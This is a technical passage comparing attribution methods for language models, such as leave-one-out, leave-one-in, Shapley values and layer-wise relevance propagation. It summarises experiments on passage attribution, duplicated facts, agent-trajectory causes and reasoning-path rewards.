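Context also matters when the features are pieces of text. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) use leave-one-out in *AttriBoT* as the standard for measuring how much each passage in a prompt contributed to a language model's response. Their v is the log-probability of the response the model gave to the full prompt. To save computation, they tried replacing the model with a smaller one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a related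 70-billion-parameter model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88. This is close to a test of model stability, although models of such different sizes need not predict similarly.

*PICASO* (2025) is one of the few papers to compare both schemes. Its leave-one-in method puts one candidate passage in front of the question and measures how well the model predicts the answer. Its leave-one-out method removes one passage from the full set. Leave-one-out identified the relevant passages more accurately on MSMARCO, a question-answering dataset. This result can't show how stable either scheme is, because it only measures accuracy.

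Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an alternative that takes less compute and needs no deletions. It divides credit for the output backwards through the network, one layer at a time. In a linear network, it gives exactly the leave-one-out scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* identifies two places in a transformer where the two methods' scores differ, both in the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens.

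Multiplication is one case where a feature's effect depends on the other features. A common LRP rule divides the credit for a product equally between its two factors. Suppose the model multiplies the inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes 2 × 3 first, the inputs get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 × 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 either way, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

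The researchers confirmed this with two small digit-reading networks that computed the same function in a different order. The correlation between the two networks' LRP scores was 0.79, while their leave-one-out scores were identical. Unlike most of the results in this section, this one tests model stability, but the test is undemanding. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so any method that uses only outputs, including leave-one-in, is certain to pass.

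The other is softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. A version of LRP called CP-LRP treats these weights as constants and skips the step. For the language model BERT, this raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.52 on the film-review sentences of the SST dataset. The gains were largest in the middle and later layers. On IMDB, which has longer reviews, the correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.26.

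However, agreement with leave-one-out does not prove that an explanation is better. The researchers also removed words in order of their scores, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured how much the effect on the output differed. A larger difference means a better ranking. On IMDB the difference was 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for ordinary LRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. On SST the three were nearly equal. IMDB's long reviews tend to repeat the same opinion, which may be why leave-one-out did so much worse there.

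### Finding the cause of an agent's action

The benchmark in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* contains 1,351 records of AI agents, each labelled with the component that mainly caused the agent's final behaviour. A language model helped produce the labels, and people reviewed them. The paper compares leave-one-out with an incremental method that reveals the components in chronological order and scores each by how much it raises the log-probability of the final behaviour.

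Incremental scores are also marginal contributions, but each is measured in the context of the components that came earlier. The first component gets its leave-one-in score and the last gets its leave-one-out score, apart from a constant factor. The table shows how often each method gave the labelled cause the highest score.

| Behaviour | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 37.2% | 62.1% |
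| Unsafe action | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| All | 53.7% | 36.9% |

Cases where the cause came immediately before the behaviour help explain why the methods differ. For refusals, leave-one-out found such causes 95% of the time and the incremental method 18%. Both methods give the last component the same score, so this gap must come from the scores of the earlier components. The incremental method scores these before the last component is added, and evidently often scores one of them higher than the last.

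The ranking reverses when the agent carries out the user's task and the cause lies further back: the incremental method found the cause 47% of the time, compared with 12% for leave-one-out. This is probably because the cause is often the user's request, and the agent's later messages and actions reveal what the user wanted, so deleting the request changes little. These figures measure agreement with the labels, so they aren't evidence that either method's scores are more stable.

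### Two passages with the same fact

The two schemes disagree most when features are redundant in this way. Suppose passages P and Q state the same fact, so a language model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with either or both passages, and 0.2 with neither.

| Score of P | With Q in the prompt | After deleting Q |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-in | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.7 |
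| Shapley and layer-1 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

Deleting Q does not change the answer or its probability, but it raises P's leave-one-out score from 0 to 0.7. Both scores are correct, since P becomes necessary only once Q is gone, but they explain the same answer from the same model very differently. P's leave-one-in score stays the same, so it does not show that P has become necessary.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had a copy of a required fact outside the location listed as evidence. They took questions that four models answered correctly and masked either the listed location or every known copy. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly.

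| Model | Copies exist, listed location masked | Copies exist, all masked | No copies, listed location masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

A test that masks only the listed location would therefore miss the dependence on the fact in 41% to 56% of cases. The estimates are rough because each model had only 25 to 32 questions with copies. But the comparison with facts that occur only once shows that the copies account for most of the surviving answers.

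When a fact appears in several places, Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether a particular location is necessary, whether the answer depends on the fact, and which copy the model used. Masking one location tests the first and masking every copy tests the second, but neither shows which copy the model used. Treating all copies as one feature makes it possible to test whether the answer depends on the fact, but the copies must be found first. Masking the copies that a program found automatically closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking them all.

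Tracing a claim to its source is harder still. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this with AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six language models. Removing the entire context scored somewhat higher, at 0.619 to 0.751. ContextCite uses more subsets, fitting an additive model to 64 random deletions, but scored only 0.507 on the one model tested. When the evidence is redundant, the model can produce the same claim from another passage or from memory, so deleting a passage has little effect whether or not the model used it.

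*Jevidence* introduces a method that predicts leave-one-out scores from a model's attention, and its results show the same weakness. It measures how often the top-ranked piece of text is one that people had marked as evidence. On questions where deleting a single marked piece lowered the probability of the answer by at least 0.05, leave-one-out was 1.2 and 4.6 percentage points behind the new method on two models. On the remaining questions it was 20 to 42 points behind. The model could answer some of these remaining questions without the document, and for those a low leave-one-out score describes the model correctly, even though it doesn't match the human labels.

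They also changed part of the prompt, which asked models to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a financial report was correct. The proposed answer was the right value, a wrong value or the letter "x". Leave-one-out's accuracy fell when the proposed answer was wrong or "x", in some cases by 60% or more, while the new method's accuracy barely changed. This resembles a test of input stability, but it compares the scores with human labels instead of with each other. It also changes the task, since a model can reject "x" without reading the report, in which case the leave-one-out scores should be low.

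*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) measures stability using prompts with duplicated or overlapping passages. Methods that remove parts of the prompt often had relatively stable rankings, but this stability is unhelpful because removing the question disrupts the response whatever the passages contain, so the question can receive most of the attribution every time.

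### Duplicated reasoning paths

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, encountered the duplicate problem when training language models to reason. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the training method rewards each correct one for what it adds to the group. Here the players are whole solutions instead of parts of an input. If M correct solutions follow the same reasoning path, the group's value is log(1 + ηM), where η is a positive constant. A second copy therefore adds less than the first. With η = 1, the scores of each copy are:

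| Number of identical solutions | Leave-one-in | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Chen and colleagues call the low leave-one-out scores "mutual masking", because each copy hides the value of the others. They use Shapley values instead, which divide the value of the path equally among its copies. When they replaced the Shapley values with leave-one-out scores, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 49.0% to 48.2%, and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 66.5% to 64.1%. A rating of how varied the solutions were also fell, from 2.58 to 2.17.

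The loss of variety is surprising, because leave-one-out favours unusual solutions more strongly than Shapley does. The training method divides a fixed total reward in proportion to the scores, so if four solutions are identical and a fifth is entirely different, the fifth gets 2.2 of the 5 units of reward under leave-one-out and 1.5 under Shapley. Mutual masking alone therefore does not explain the result. The experiment measures how well the trained model reasons. The difference of 0.8 points on the first attempt is small and could be due to chance in training.
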